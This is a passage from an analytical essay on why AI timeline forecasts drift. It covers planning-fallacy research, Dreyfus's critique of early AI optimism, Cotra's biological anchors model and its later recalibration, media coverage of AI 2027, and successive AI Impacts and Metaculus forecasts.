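Remembering past delays did not help much. In another of their experiments, 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. A control group predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. A second group first recalled that they usually finished such work about a day before the deadline, but their predictions were still a day too short. A third group also had to describe how they might finish this assignment at their usual time, and their average prediction of 7.0 days was right. Individual errors in this group were about as large as in the others, but they went in both directions. Students who finished late tended to blame temporary causes specific to the assignment, which gave them little reason to predict a later date next time.

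Suppose a forecaster makes the thesis students' error throughout a long project, always predicting 61% of the time actually left. If the project will take 20 years, the forecaster first predicts completion in year 12. After ten years, the forecaster expects six more, which moves the date to year 16. The date slips by about 0.4 years per year, but the predicted wait still shrinks from 12 years to six. Markram's predicted wait for a simulated brain stayed at ten years from 2008 to 2013, so a planning fallacy of constant proportion can't fully explain the drift.

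The planning fallacy also applies mainly to people's own projects. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when someone else would finish, the observers' estimates were too long. The fallacy therefore explains Markram's dates better than those of a survey respondent predicting the whole field's progress. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) add in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that managers can often estimate how long hard work will take if they aren't directly involved in it, but that insights are much harder to predict. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since the nineteenth century.

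The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that AI researchers were making a different mistake, which was to take a first success for the start of steady progress. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos played legal chess on a reduced board and beat a weak player, and a year later Simon predicted a computer world champion within ten years. In 1960 the chess program that Simon had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice. Herbert Gelernter's geometry program, which could prove school theorems, led to an even shorter forecast. Gelernter wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but in 1963 they were not.

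Early success is misleading because researchers tend to solve the easy problems first. Dreyfus quotes the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who described how quick progress in the first year of machine translation convinced many researchers that a working system was close. They had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones. Dreyfus compares such researchers to a man who tries to reach the moon by climbing a tree and makes good progress until he gets to the top.

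Early researchers also had trouble telling which problems would be easy for computers. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on AI proposed that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Armstrong and colleagues think this forecast was plausible at the time, because computers could already do calculations that only very able people could manage, and parsing English didn't look much harder. It turned out to be far harder. Tasks that are easy for people are often hard for computers, and vice versa, which researchers now call Moravec's paradox.

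Forecasters who make this mistake move their dates earlier after each success and later when progress stalls. Dreyfus made the opposite mistake and took the stall of the 1960s as a sign that digital computers were near their limit. Armstrong and colleagues credit him with predicting, mostly for the right reasons, that the optimism would fade. But computers went on to beat every human at chess and to translate most passages at least understandably.

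Plans can also leave out steps. A student article from Colby College describes a 2008 study by Forsyth and Burt, who found that people underestimate how long a task will take by a smaller amount when they estimate each part separately and add up the results. Estimates of a whole task therefore probably leave out some parts.

Some recent AI forecasts may leave out steps too. The research organisation METR measures the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of programming task, measured by how long it takes people, that a system can complete at a given success rate. A forecaster might extend the trend in time horizons until AI can do tasks that take people months, and assume that AI which outperforms people at nearly everything will arrive soon afterwards. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues against this assumption in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*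 (Redwood Research, November 2025). METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and METR compares AI with good engineers rather than the best ones. Greenblatt also expects many rarely used skills to be hard to automate. He thinks that even after AI can do all the engineering in an AI company, it might need another one to four years to master everything else.

If a plan leaves out later steps, the early milestones can arrive on time while the final date keeps slipping. Each newly discovered step delays the final date by roughly the time that step takes. If a forecaster discovers an extra year of work every year, the forecast date will always be the same number of years away.

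Other forecasters assume funding that never comes, as Moravec did for his early dates. In 1871 British Columbia joined Canada on condition that a railway would reach the west coast by 1881, but an economic depression and political changes delayed it until 1885. Such a forecast moves later when the money fails to arrive, then does not change unless funding falls again. The forecaster may still have been right about what the money would have achieved.

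### Errors that make dates too late

People who extrapolate exponential growth in a straight line underestimate it. Suppose the time horizon has just grown from one hour to two in six months. If it keeps doubling every six months, it will reach 64 hours in two and a half years. The forecaster in this table instead assumes that every six months it will grow by the same number of hours as it did in the last six months.

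| Forecast made in | Time horizon | Gain in the last six months | Predicted date for 64 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 2 hours | 1 hour | Year 31 |
| Year 1 | 8 hours | 4 hours | Year 8 |
| Year 2 | 32 hours | 16 hours | Year 3 |

The forecast date moves 23 years earlier in the first year and five years earlier in the second. This error therefore produces a series of revisions towards earlier dates, with the largest first.

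Todd admits to a subtler version of this error. He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, and so expected the next gain to be more like 10% to 12%. (The rule only works for low scores, since no score can double past 100%.)

Forecasts can also be too late because forecasters expect a fast trend to return to its old rate. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes a similar mistake from January 2026. The longest time horizon METR had measured at a 50% success rate was then about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The trend since 2019 implied a little under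 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra predicted 24 to allow for some recent acceleration. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for the next model, with a margin of error from 5 to 66, and Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours.

Greenblatt had also expected progress to be slower in 2026 than in 2025. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he reversed that view and raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

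It is reasonable to expect some slowdown, because an unusually fast period may be partly luck. But if the fast trend continues, forecasts that assume a slowdown will steadily move earlier. Suppose the time horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles every four. A forecaster who assumes the midpoint, five and a half months, expects five doublings to take 27.5 months. Each doubling then comes a month and a half sooner than expected, so the forecast date moves a month and a half earlier every four months, until the milestone arrives after 20 months.

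Forecasters can also choose a date because it sounds respectable. In 2021 Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, roughly agreed with Karnofsky that transformative AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. According to the AI Futures Project, he was using a rule of thumb that people interested in AI are biased towards short timelines, or selected for having them. He moved his date to about 2050 in 2022, after underestimating progress on two standard tests, and to 2035 by mid-2024. He thinks the last change, from 2038 to 2035, came at least partly from spending time around people who expected AI sooner.

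Lifland's rule of thumb had some basis, since researchers who work on AGI tend to give earlier dates than other AI researchers. But a forecaster can't use it to work out how large a correction to make. If people keep predicting AGI in whatever number of years their colleagues find sensible, their dates move a year later every year until opinion changes, and then many of the dates shift sharply at once. Their agreement adds little evidence, because they are partly copying each other.

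### What do forecasters gain from their dates?

Some forecasters benefit from giving an early date whether or not they believe it. Buehler and colleagues note that supporters of large construction projects may deliberately underestimate cost and time to win political approval. The heads of AI companies need investors, and a date two or three years away attracts more money and attention than one thirty years away.

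Forecasters who want to avoid being proved wrong tend to give distant dates, or none at all. Dreyfus quotes the editors of a 1963 anthology, who wrote that nobody had given any reason why machines should never reach human intelligence. He points out that an alchemist could have said the same about the philosopher's stone. Forecasters can also give an early date to attract attention and add a word like "could" so that they can later say they made no firm prediction.

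Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, may have become more optimistic even though his forecasts seem to stay two or three years away. In August 2023, he said that within two or three years AI might seem like a generally well-educated human in an hour's conversation. In February 2025, he wrote that AI systems might resemble "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. The near date slipped by about a year in eighteen months, but the second milestone is much harder than the first.

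Anthropic's official position is also hard to determine. Amodei had written in an essay that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026". In March 2025, an Anthropic blog post cited that essay and said "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, but the company's submission to the US government used "could". In his Redwood Research analysis, Greenblatt interpreted the company's position as a probability of about 50% and gave his own estimate as about 6%.

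Greenblatt worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to see what would have to happen first. AI would have to make Anthropic's research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and automate their work completely by December. METR's trend implied much less capable AI at the end of 2026, able to complete 16-hour tasks half the time and three-hour tasks 80% of the time. Greenblatt would count the prediction as clearly false if by July 2027 AI was obviously unable to automate AI research, other scientific research that people can do remotely, or most remote office jobs. But one failure would not prove much, since a forecaster who gives a 50% chance should expect to be wrong half the time.

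Dates given by companies may be targets as well as forecasts. OpenAI has given March 2028 as its date for automated AI research, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described this as an internal goal and said the date might be quite wrong. If OpenAI misses it, outsiders won't know whether the company misjudged the difficulty or set an ambitious target.

The company leaders' recent forecasts have been only slightly too early. Todd finds that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. He also reports that AI reached an 80% success rate on three-hour tasks in April 2026, eight months ahead of the trend Greenblatt had used. This weakens Greenblatt's case against the early-2027 prediction, though that prediction may still turn out to be wrong.

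Todd's results are a good reason to take the leaders' short-range forecasts seriously. They are weaker evidence for the leaders' AGI dates, because it is easier to predict what a company will achieve in six months than when AI will be able to do almost everything. The results also don't show that the leaders' forecasts are free of bias. When progress is fast, someone who always says "two years" will look accurate, whether they say it from insight or from a wish to raise money.

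### How can a record drift when nobody changes their mind?

The record can drift simply because people stop forecasting once their dates have passed. If ten people in 2000 predict human-level AI for 2005, 2010 and so on, up to 2050, their median date is between 2025 and 2030. If nobody changes their forecast, but those whose dates pass without AI stop forecasting, six people are left at the end of 2020, with a median between 2035 and 2040. The group's median has moved ten years later in twenty years.

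Real forecasters sometimes stop publishing updates. Dreyfus says that Newell, Shaw and Simon published nothing about their chess program for three years while it was losing its few games. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Greenblatt's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* guessed that Anthropic might quietly drop its prediction. If a company stops repeating a date, the record shows neither a failure nor a revision.

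Writers also remember bold claims better than cautious ones. In 1955 Newell wrote that his proposed methods for computer chess were so complicated that nobody could predict whether they would work, but Simon's ten-year prediction of 1957 is far better known. Suppose that in every decade some researchers expect AI in ten years and others in fifty, but later writers quote only the first group. The quoted dates will move back ten years every decade even if the mix of views among researchers never changes.

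Claims can get stronger as people repeat them. Newell, Shaw and Simon had described their unfinished chess program as good in the opening. In 1959 the mathematician Norbert Wiener told an audience that chess machines could answer a master's moves correctly into the middle game.

Forecasters shouldn't rely on memory instead of the original text, because people tend to misremember their past predictions as correct. Even with the text, they may score themselves generously. One review that Kurzweil commissioned of his own predictions rated 102 of 108 as correct. Armstrong and colleagues asked nine volunteers to judge 172 statements about 2009 from his 1999 book, and 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". That is a good result for such specific predictions, but far below the score in Kurzweil's review. A forecaster who counts most misses as successes has little reason to revise a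 forecast, and may keep the same date when it should have changed.

Changes in who answers a survey can greatly shift its median forecast. If everyone at AGI conferences expected human-level AI in 2035 and everyone else expected it in 2065, the median would be 2065 when 40% of respondents came from the conferences and 2035 when 60% did. Short-range forecasts can shift for the same reason. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict higher test scores. If a later survey attracts more of these people, it will seem to show growing optimism about both.

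The definition of a forecast milestone can become looser or stricter over time. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. When Gelernter's program found a proof that the angles at the base of an isosceles triangle are equal, the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby praised it as one that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that the proof dated from about AD 300. If such a proof counts as important and new, the forecast looks much closer to success than it was. Amodei's milestones became stricter, moving from AI that talks like an educated person to AI that outdoes Nobel Prize winners. A stricter test produces a later date even if the forecaster's view of progress hasn't changed.

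Forecasters can also change their view of what a milestone requires without redefining it. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo had thought AI would need a time horizon of three years to automate coding, but he lowered that to one year after seeing Claude Opus 4.6. His date became earlier because he had learned something about the task.

### The headlines of January 2026

Confusion between modes and medians can also make a revision look larger than it was. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, who wrote *AI 2027*, released a new forecasting model in December 2025. The next month, several news outlets compared its results with the year in the scenario's title. The Guardian's story, which the Irish Examiner reprinted as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes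 back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) gave the new date as 2030. Inc. magazine's *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) went furthest, saying that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027 and now expected superintelligence in 2034.

The newspapers were right that the authors' dates had moved later, but the AI Futures Project found several errors in how they reported the change:

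- The Guardian, Inc. and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. In fact 2027 was only the mode, and they had stressed how unsure they were.
- The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared that mode with what the new model produced when every input was at its median. The Washington Post also compared it with Kokotajlo's new medians.
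- The same four papers implied that the date shown on the model's website was Kokotajlo's. By default the site used Lifland's inputs, as a note on the page explained, and Lifland expected AI later.

The effect of these errors is clearest in the authors' own AGI dates. In the table, a year without a month means the middle of that year, as it does for the AI Futures Project.

| Comparison | Earlier date | Later date | Apparent delay |
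|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's old and new medians | Mid-2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's old mode and new median | Mid-2027 | December 2030 | 3.5 years |
| Lifland's old and new medians | Mid-2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's old mode and Lifland's new median | Mid-2027 | January 2035 | 7.5 years |

The last comparison makes the delay look three times as long as it really was for Kokotajlo. Most of the extra five years comes from a disagreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland that already existed when they published *AI 2027*. Using the model's raw output would exaggerate the delay further, because Lifland's median for AGI was a year and a half earlier than the model's date.

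Inc. also got the scenario's milestones wrong. By Greenblatt's reading, AI in *AI 2027* becomes a superhuman programmer around March 2027 and first matches Anthropic's description of powerful AI in September. Superintelligence comes after that, so April 2027 is too early for it even in the scenario.

The authors accepted some of the blame because they hadn't reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. They have since added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and changed the website to show results from Kokotajlo's inputs by default.

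## Why was the 2020 brain-based forecast revised to earlier dates?

Moravec's dates moved later, but the best-known brain-based forecast of recent years has moved earlier. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when a company could afford to train a transformative model, meaning an AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. She put the median near 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, and a later version of the model gives about 2030 with growth rates measured since 2020. The largest correction was to the rate at which researchers find ways to train AI with less computing. The estimate of the brain's computing power contributed little to the change.

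### How the model works

Moravec asked when a computer would run as fast as a brain. Cotra asked how much computing it would take to train such a system, which is far more. The model first estimates this total for someone using the algorithms of 2020, then works out when a company could pay for it. For four of its six anchors, the total comes from a short formula:

*training FLOP* = *F* × *H* × *N*

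*F* is the computing the AI does per subjective second, which is the time the AI takes to process as much data as a person can in one second. Cotra started from a central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and raised it to 10^16, assuming 2020 designs were somewhat less efficient than the brain. *N* is the number of training examples, which depends on the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts). For three of the four anchors, Cotra expected about 3 × 10^14 parameters, and the median number of examples was about 22 trillion. For the fourth, the genome anchor, Cotra assumed far fewer parameters, so it needs fewer examples.

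*H* is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change to the AI made it better or worse. For predicting the next word, *H* is about a second, but for learning a difficult new skill it might be months or years. With a horizon of 30 seconds, the formula gives 10^16 × 30 × 2.2 × 10^13, or about 7 × 10^30 FLOP. Cotra considered *H* the largest source of uncertainty and split it into three ranges.

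| Anchor | What it compares training to | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with *H* up to about 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes, with *H* of several years | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with *H* up to about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
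| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with *H* up to about 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computing in animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | | 10% |

The evolution anchor assumes that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's, running at 10^4 FLOP/s. Over 10^16 seconds, their total computation comes to 10^41 FLOP. The lifetime anchor assumes a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, which comes to 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand, partly because AI learns from far more data than people do. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text.

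Cotra also ruled out any requirement below 10^23 FLOP, an amount companies had already used on single systems, and gave less weight to requirements up to 10^27 FLOP. If so little computing were enough, some company would probably have built a transformative model already, or at least a very profitable one. This argument removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability.

To turn the requirement into a date, the model extrapolates three trends, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarizes:

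- **Algorithms:** the computing needed for a given result halves every two to three years or so, up to a limit that differs between anchors.
- **Hardware:** the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, then levels off after a millionfold fall.
- **Spending:** the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025. The cost then doubles every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

These trends determine the growth of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. From 2025, they imply growth of at most about 2.6-fold a year (1.41 × 1.32 × 1.41). In Cotra's model, the chance that someone could afford to train a transformative model was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

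### Cotra's own revision

Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved the median to about 2040 and raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The most important reason was that Cotra now thought a less capable model could be transformative. She had imagined that it would need to do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon develop AI that could do the rest. Such a model could probably be smaller and might learn from shorter examples, so both *F* and *H* fell.

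Cotra also corrected the estimated price of computing. The original estimate was based on an old chip and the rental prices that small customers pay, and it understated how much of a chip's speed training uses. Together these errors made computing in 2020 seem nearly ten times as expensive as it was. Correcting a tenfold error moves the date only about two and a half years earlier if effective compute grows 2.6-fold a year.

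The reasons for the update did not include a new measurement of algorithmic progress. One reader asked whether Cotra still assumed that efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, since newer data suggested that it doubled every year.

### What the 2025 check found

In 2023 Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared that version's inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports the results and applies most of them to Cotra's model too.

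Cotra and Davidson had predicted spending and hardware prices fairly well. They had left out the length of training runs, which also grew. Their largest error was in algorithms, which they expected to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the measured figure was 3.0. As a result, effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. (The 3.6 is higher than the 2.6 calculated above, perhaps because Cotra expected spending to rise especially fast before 2025.)

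When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, the forecast moved from 2043 to about 2030. A simple calculation gives nearly the same result. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and the medium-horizon anchor is about 10^35, so the gap in 2020 was about twelve orders of magnitude. The waiting-time formula used for Moravec's forecasts gives 12 / log10(3.6), or about 22 years, at the expected rate, and 12 / log10(10.7), or about 12 years, at the measured rate. The table also shows the results of correcting only one of the two errors.

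| Rates used | Growth per year | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both as expected | 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| Measured computing, expected algorithms | 4.7-fold | 18 | 2038 |
| Expected computing, measured algorithms | 8.3-fold | 13 | 2033 |
| Both as measured | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting only the forecast's assumption about algorithms brings the date forward by nine of the ten years, compared with four years for correcting only its assumption about growth in computing.

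Cotra had taken the algorithmic trend mainly from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained successive image classifiers until each matched AlexNet, the best system of 2012, and found that the computing needed halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on a narrow test like image classification, but could not yet test a design on a transformative task.

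The adjustment went in the wrong direction, but even the original estimate of 16 months would have been too slow. It corresponds to 1.7-fold progress a year, which would have closed the gap in about 18 years instead of 22. Astral Codex Ten also says in the comments on the 2026 article that rounding the estimate the other way would still have left the date far too late.

The deeper problem was that Hernandez and Brown had measured the computing needed to match AlexNet, an old standard that was easy to reach by 2019, while Cotra needed to estimate the computing required to reach a standard that no AI had yet met. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Christiano had described a similar effect in chess, in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. Hardware seems to matter more if the goal is to win the 1995 computer chess championship, since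 modern software could have done it with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing, but modern hardware would have cut the cost by much more than a thousandfold. Software seems to matter far more if the goal is to match the best programs of 2015, because the old programs couldn't play that well on any realistic amount of hardware.

### Can biology date AI at all?

Yudkowsky's 2021 essay had rejected the whole approach. He argued that the date of AI depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know about intelligence, and how much computing AI needs at each level of knowledge. He said forecasters can extrapolate the first from a graph, but not knowing either of the other two is enough to make the date unreliable. He cited Platt's law and Moravec's 2010 date as historical evidence. By his account, the supercomputer Moravec had predicted arrived in 2008, and strong AI did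 not follow. But Moravec's date was only for the hardware, so this example supports Yudkowsky's argument less than it seems to.

Yudkowsky also thought the brain was a poor guide to how much computing AI needs. A typical neuron can fire only about 200 times a second, so the brain must do a huge number of things at once, while a chip can do billions of steps a second, one after another. Engineers who understood intelligence well enough could therefore build a mind that used fewer operations than a brain. He expected AI before 2050, either because deep learning would succeed early or because someone would discover a better approach first.

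One of Yudkowsky's objections concerned the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, the input that later proved wrong. He argued that if algorithms improved as slowly as Cotra assumed, the methods of 2006 should have been able to play Go at a professional level with only 8 to 16 times the computing of AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion in 2016. Astral Codex Ten's 2022 review quoted his challenge to try it. At the rate measured since 2020, ten years of algorithmic progress reduces the computing needed by a factor of about 60,000, so his doubts about the smaller figure look justified.

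In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky argued that most of the essay's critique targeted assumptions Cotra explicitly didn't make about how transformative AI would be developed and how closely its arrival would follow the compute estimates. In a 2021 AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra treated the date when training becomes affordable as a stand-in for the arrival date, which could be earlier if researchers found a cheaper route to transformative AI, or later if regulation held it up.

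Carl Shulman, another AI forecaster, defended the emphasis on computing in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He pointed out that the computing used in AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour had grown by only a few. He argued that forecasters should use both but pay most attention to whichever has changed most. Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, objected that even a constant number of researchers produces better algorithms every year. The 2025 check supports Kosoy on this point, since algorithmic efficiency grew almost as fast as computing (3.0-fold a year against 3.6-fold).

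The evidence up to late 2026 supports Yudkowsky's view that 2050 was too late, but not his stronger claim that the method could never work. Astral Codex Ten judged in February 2026 that no new paradigm had replaced deep learning and that progress had mostly stayed smooth and measurable, as Cotra had assumed. The rerun date of 2030 is also close to recent forecasts made with other methods, including the AI Futures Project's. This agreement can't confirm the anchors, because nobody yet knows how much computing transformative AI will take.

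The anchors are starting to be tested. If effective compute has kept growing at the measured rate since GPT-3, it passed the lifetime anchor in about 2025, reached roughly 10^30 FLOP by late 2026 and will reach the short-horizon anchor around the start of 2028. AI has not yet had an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which counts against the lifetime anchor, though Cotra gave it only a 5% weight. If transformative AI arrives around 2028, the short-horizon anchor will look about right, and the medium-horizon anchor, which Cotra thought most likely, will have been thousands of times too high.

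Yudkowsky has not changed his mind. His 2025 post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* invited people to dispute his criticism of Open Philanthropy. One commenter replied that it wasn't obvious that Cotra's dates had held up worse than his, since in 2017 he had made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by January 2030. In the same discussion, Kokotajlo recalled adjusting the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet soon after its release and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky saw this as a reason to distrust the method, because if it can give either 2030 or 2050, it may only be making the user's intuition look rigorous. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions. I think the objection is strongest for inputs that nobody can measure, such as *H*. Data has largely settled the dispute over algorithmic progress.

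Later modellers still use effective compute but rely less on comparisons with the brain. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's original model instead used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute it would take to automate coding.

### Why the model's range did not warn anyone

*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists Cotra's published medians as 2090 under conservative assumptions and 2040 under aggressive ones. Even the aggressive median was ten years later than the rerun's result, and her best guess gave only about an 8% chance by 2030.

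According to Astral Codex Ten, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, identified the cause two years after Cotra's report. Cotra's model spread its probability over many possible training requirements, but used single values for how fast computing got cheaper and how fast algorithms improved. Hobbhahn concluded that the model was overconfident, and correctly expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra assumed.

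An error in the growth rate can shift the forecast more than a large error in the requirement. At 3.6-fold growth, lowering the requirement by four orders of magnitude brings the date forward by seven years. For a twelve-order gap, correcting the growth rate to 10.7-fold brings it forward by ten years with the requirement unchanged. If Cotra had considered the two rates equally likely, half of the probability for that gap would have fallen around 2032 instead of 2042.

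The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist had complained more broadly that the model was an elaborate way of restating the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running growth in computing power, would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, even an absurdly expensive method becomes affordable. Moore's law has not been the weak point so far. But nostalgebraist also noted in passing that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers, and was right that a complicated model could depend on one or two poorly supported numbers.

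Other inputs can move the date just as far in the opposite direction. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar (2023) ran Cotra's model with predictions that about thirty superforecasters made in a 2022 tournament, leaving the model's training requirements unchanged.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Price of computing halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
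| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| That cost then doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Computing needed for a fixed result halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Resulting median date | 2050 | About 2090 |

Slower growth in spending accounted for more of the forty-year delay than any other input. The superforecasters were closer than Cotra on algorithms, though they were forecasting only image classification. Their spending forecast of $35 million was wrong almost at once, as Epoch AI estimated that a training run had already cost more than that by 2023. Hadshar warns that the superforecasters probably wouldn't have accepted the model. When asked directly, they gave transformative AI less than a 4% chance by 2070, while the model produced about 35% with their inputs.

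In passages that Hadshar quotes, Cotra called her hardware price forecast the one "most likely to be knowably mistaken" and acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The hardware price trend she forecast turned out to be fairly accurate. By the end of 2022, Epoch AI had estimated that better algorithms were halving the required computing every nine months, so anyone rerunning the model then could have found most of the error three years before Crox did.

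## Which way have forecasts moved since 2016?

Cotra was one of many forecasters who moved to earlier dates in the early 2020s. According to Sarma and colleagues, expert forecasts of AGI shifted from around mid-century towards the near term in the five years to early 2026, and prediction markets and computing-based models came to centre on the 2030s. But AI researchers as a group barely changed their date for HLMI between 2016 and 2022, and several well-known forecasters moved to later dates in 2025, then to earlier ones in 2026.

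### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2022 survey had about 700 participants from two conferences, according to AI Impacts, and the 2023 survey had 2,778 from six conferences and journals.

The surveys include questions about when machines will reach HLMI, which covers every task, and full automation of labour, which covers every occupation. Both questions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption.

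| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2016 date for full automation comes from the background notes to the prediction-market question *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*. The other dates come from Grace and colleagues.

Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while their date for full automation moved 26 years later. In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, both dates moved earlier, by 13 years for HLMI and 48 years for full automation.

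The large swings in the date for full automation partly reflect how Grace and colleagues calculate it. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, average the curves, and find the year when the average reaches 50%. Half of the respondents give probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so their forecasts beyond 50 years are extrapolated from the fitted curves. In 2022 the 50% date was 142 years away, so a small change in people's answers could move it by decades. The fall from 2164 to 2116 was statistically significant among respondents who named a year for each probability, so it is probably not due to chance, but its exact size is not very informative.

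The 13-year fall for HLMI is better supported. The 2023 survey added four publication venues, but Grace and colleagues found that this change in who took part had no notable effect on opinion. Background can still matter, as respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did. The form of the question doesn't explain the fall either. Even the form that produces later dates gave a forecast of 34 years in 2023, compared with 37 years from both forms combined in 2022.

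However, the same researchers' forecasts for narrower tasks hardly moved. Across the 32 tasks included in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected dates moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Most of the tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had little room to move earlier. Still, the contrast suggests that researchers' general outlook changed more than their views of particular tasks between the two surveys, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released.

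The headline date also depends on how analysts summarize the answers. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski pooled the 2023 answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight and found that the median expert gave a 20% chance of full automability by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. The same survey therefore supports either a 50% chance by 2047 or a 20% chance by 2048. Comparing the usual figure from one survey with Adamczewski's kind of figure from another would show a large apparent drift even if every respondent had given the same answers both times.

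AI Impacts ran its fourth survey, of more than 1,000 researchers, in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. Meanwhile, analysts kept using the older results. In early 2026, for example, Sarma and colleagues cited 2047 as the latest large survey's date for HLMI, a figure based on answers from October 2023. On at least one question, the fourth survey moved the other way, toward a later date. The 2023 respondents thought AI would be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years, or about 2050. According to Todd, the median in the 2024 survey was about 2054. If the two figures are comparable, the forecast date moved about four years later between surveys held a little over a year apart.

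### Metaculus and LEAP

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts. In 2020 its forecast put AGI about 50 years away. By December 2024 the median was 2031, nearly forty years earlier than the 2020 forecast. By February 2026 it had moved later, to 2033, and it was still February 2033 on 4 September 2026, according to a reader's comment on a blog post by AI Futures Project.

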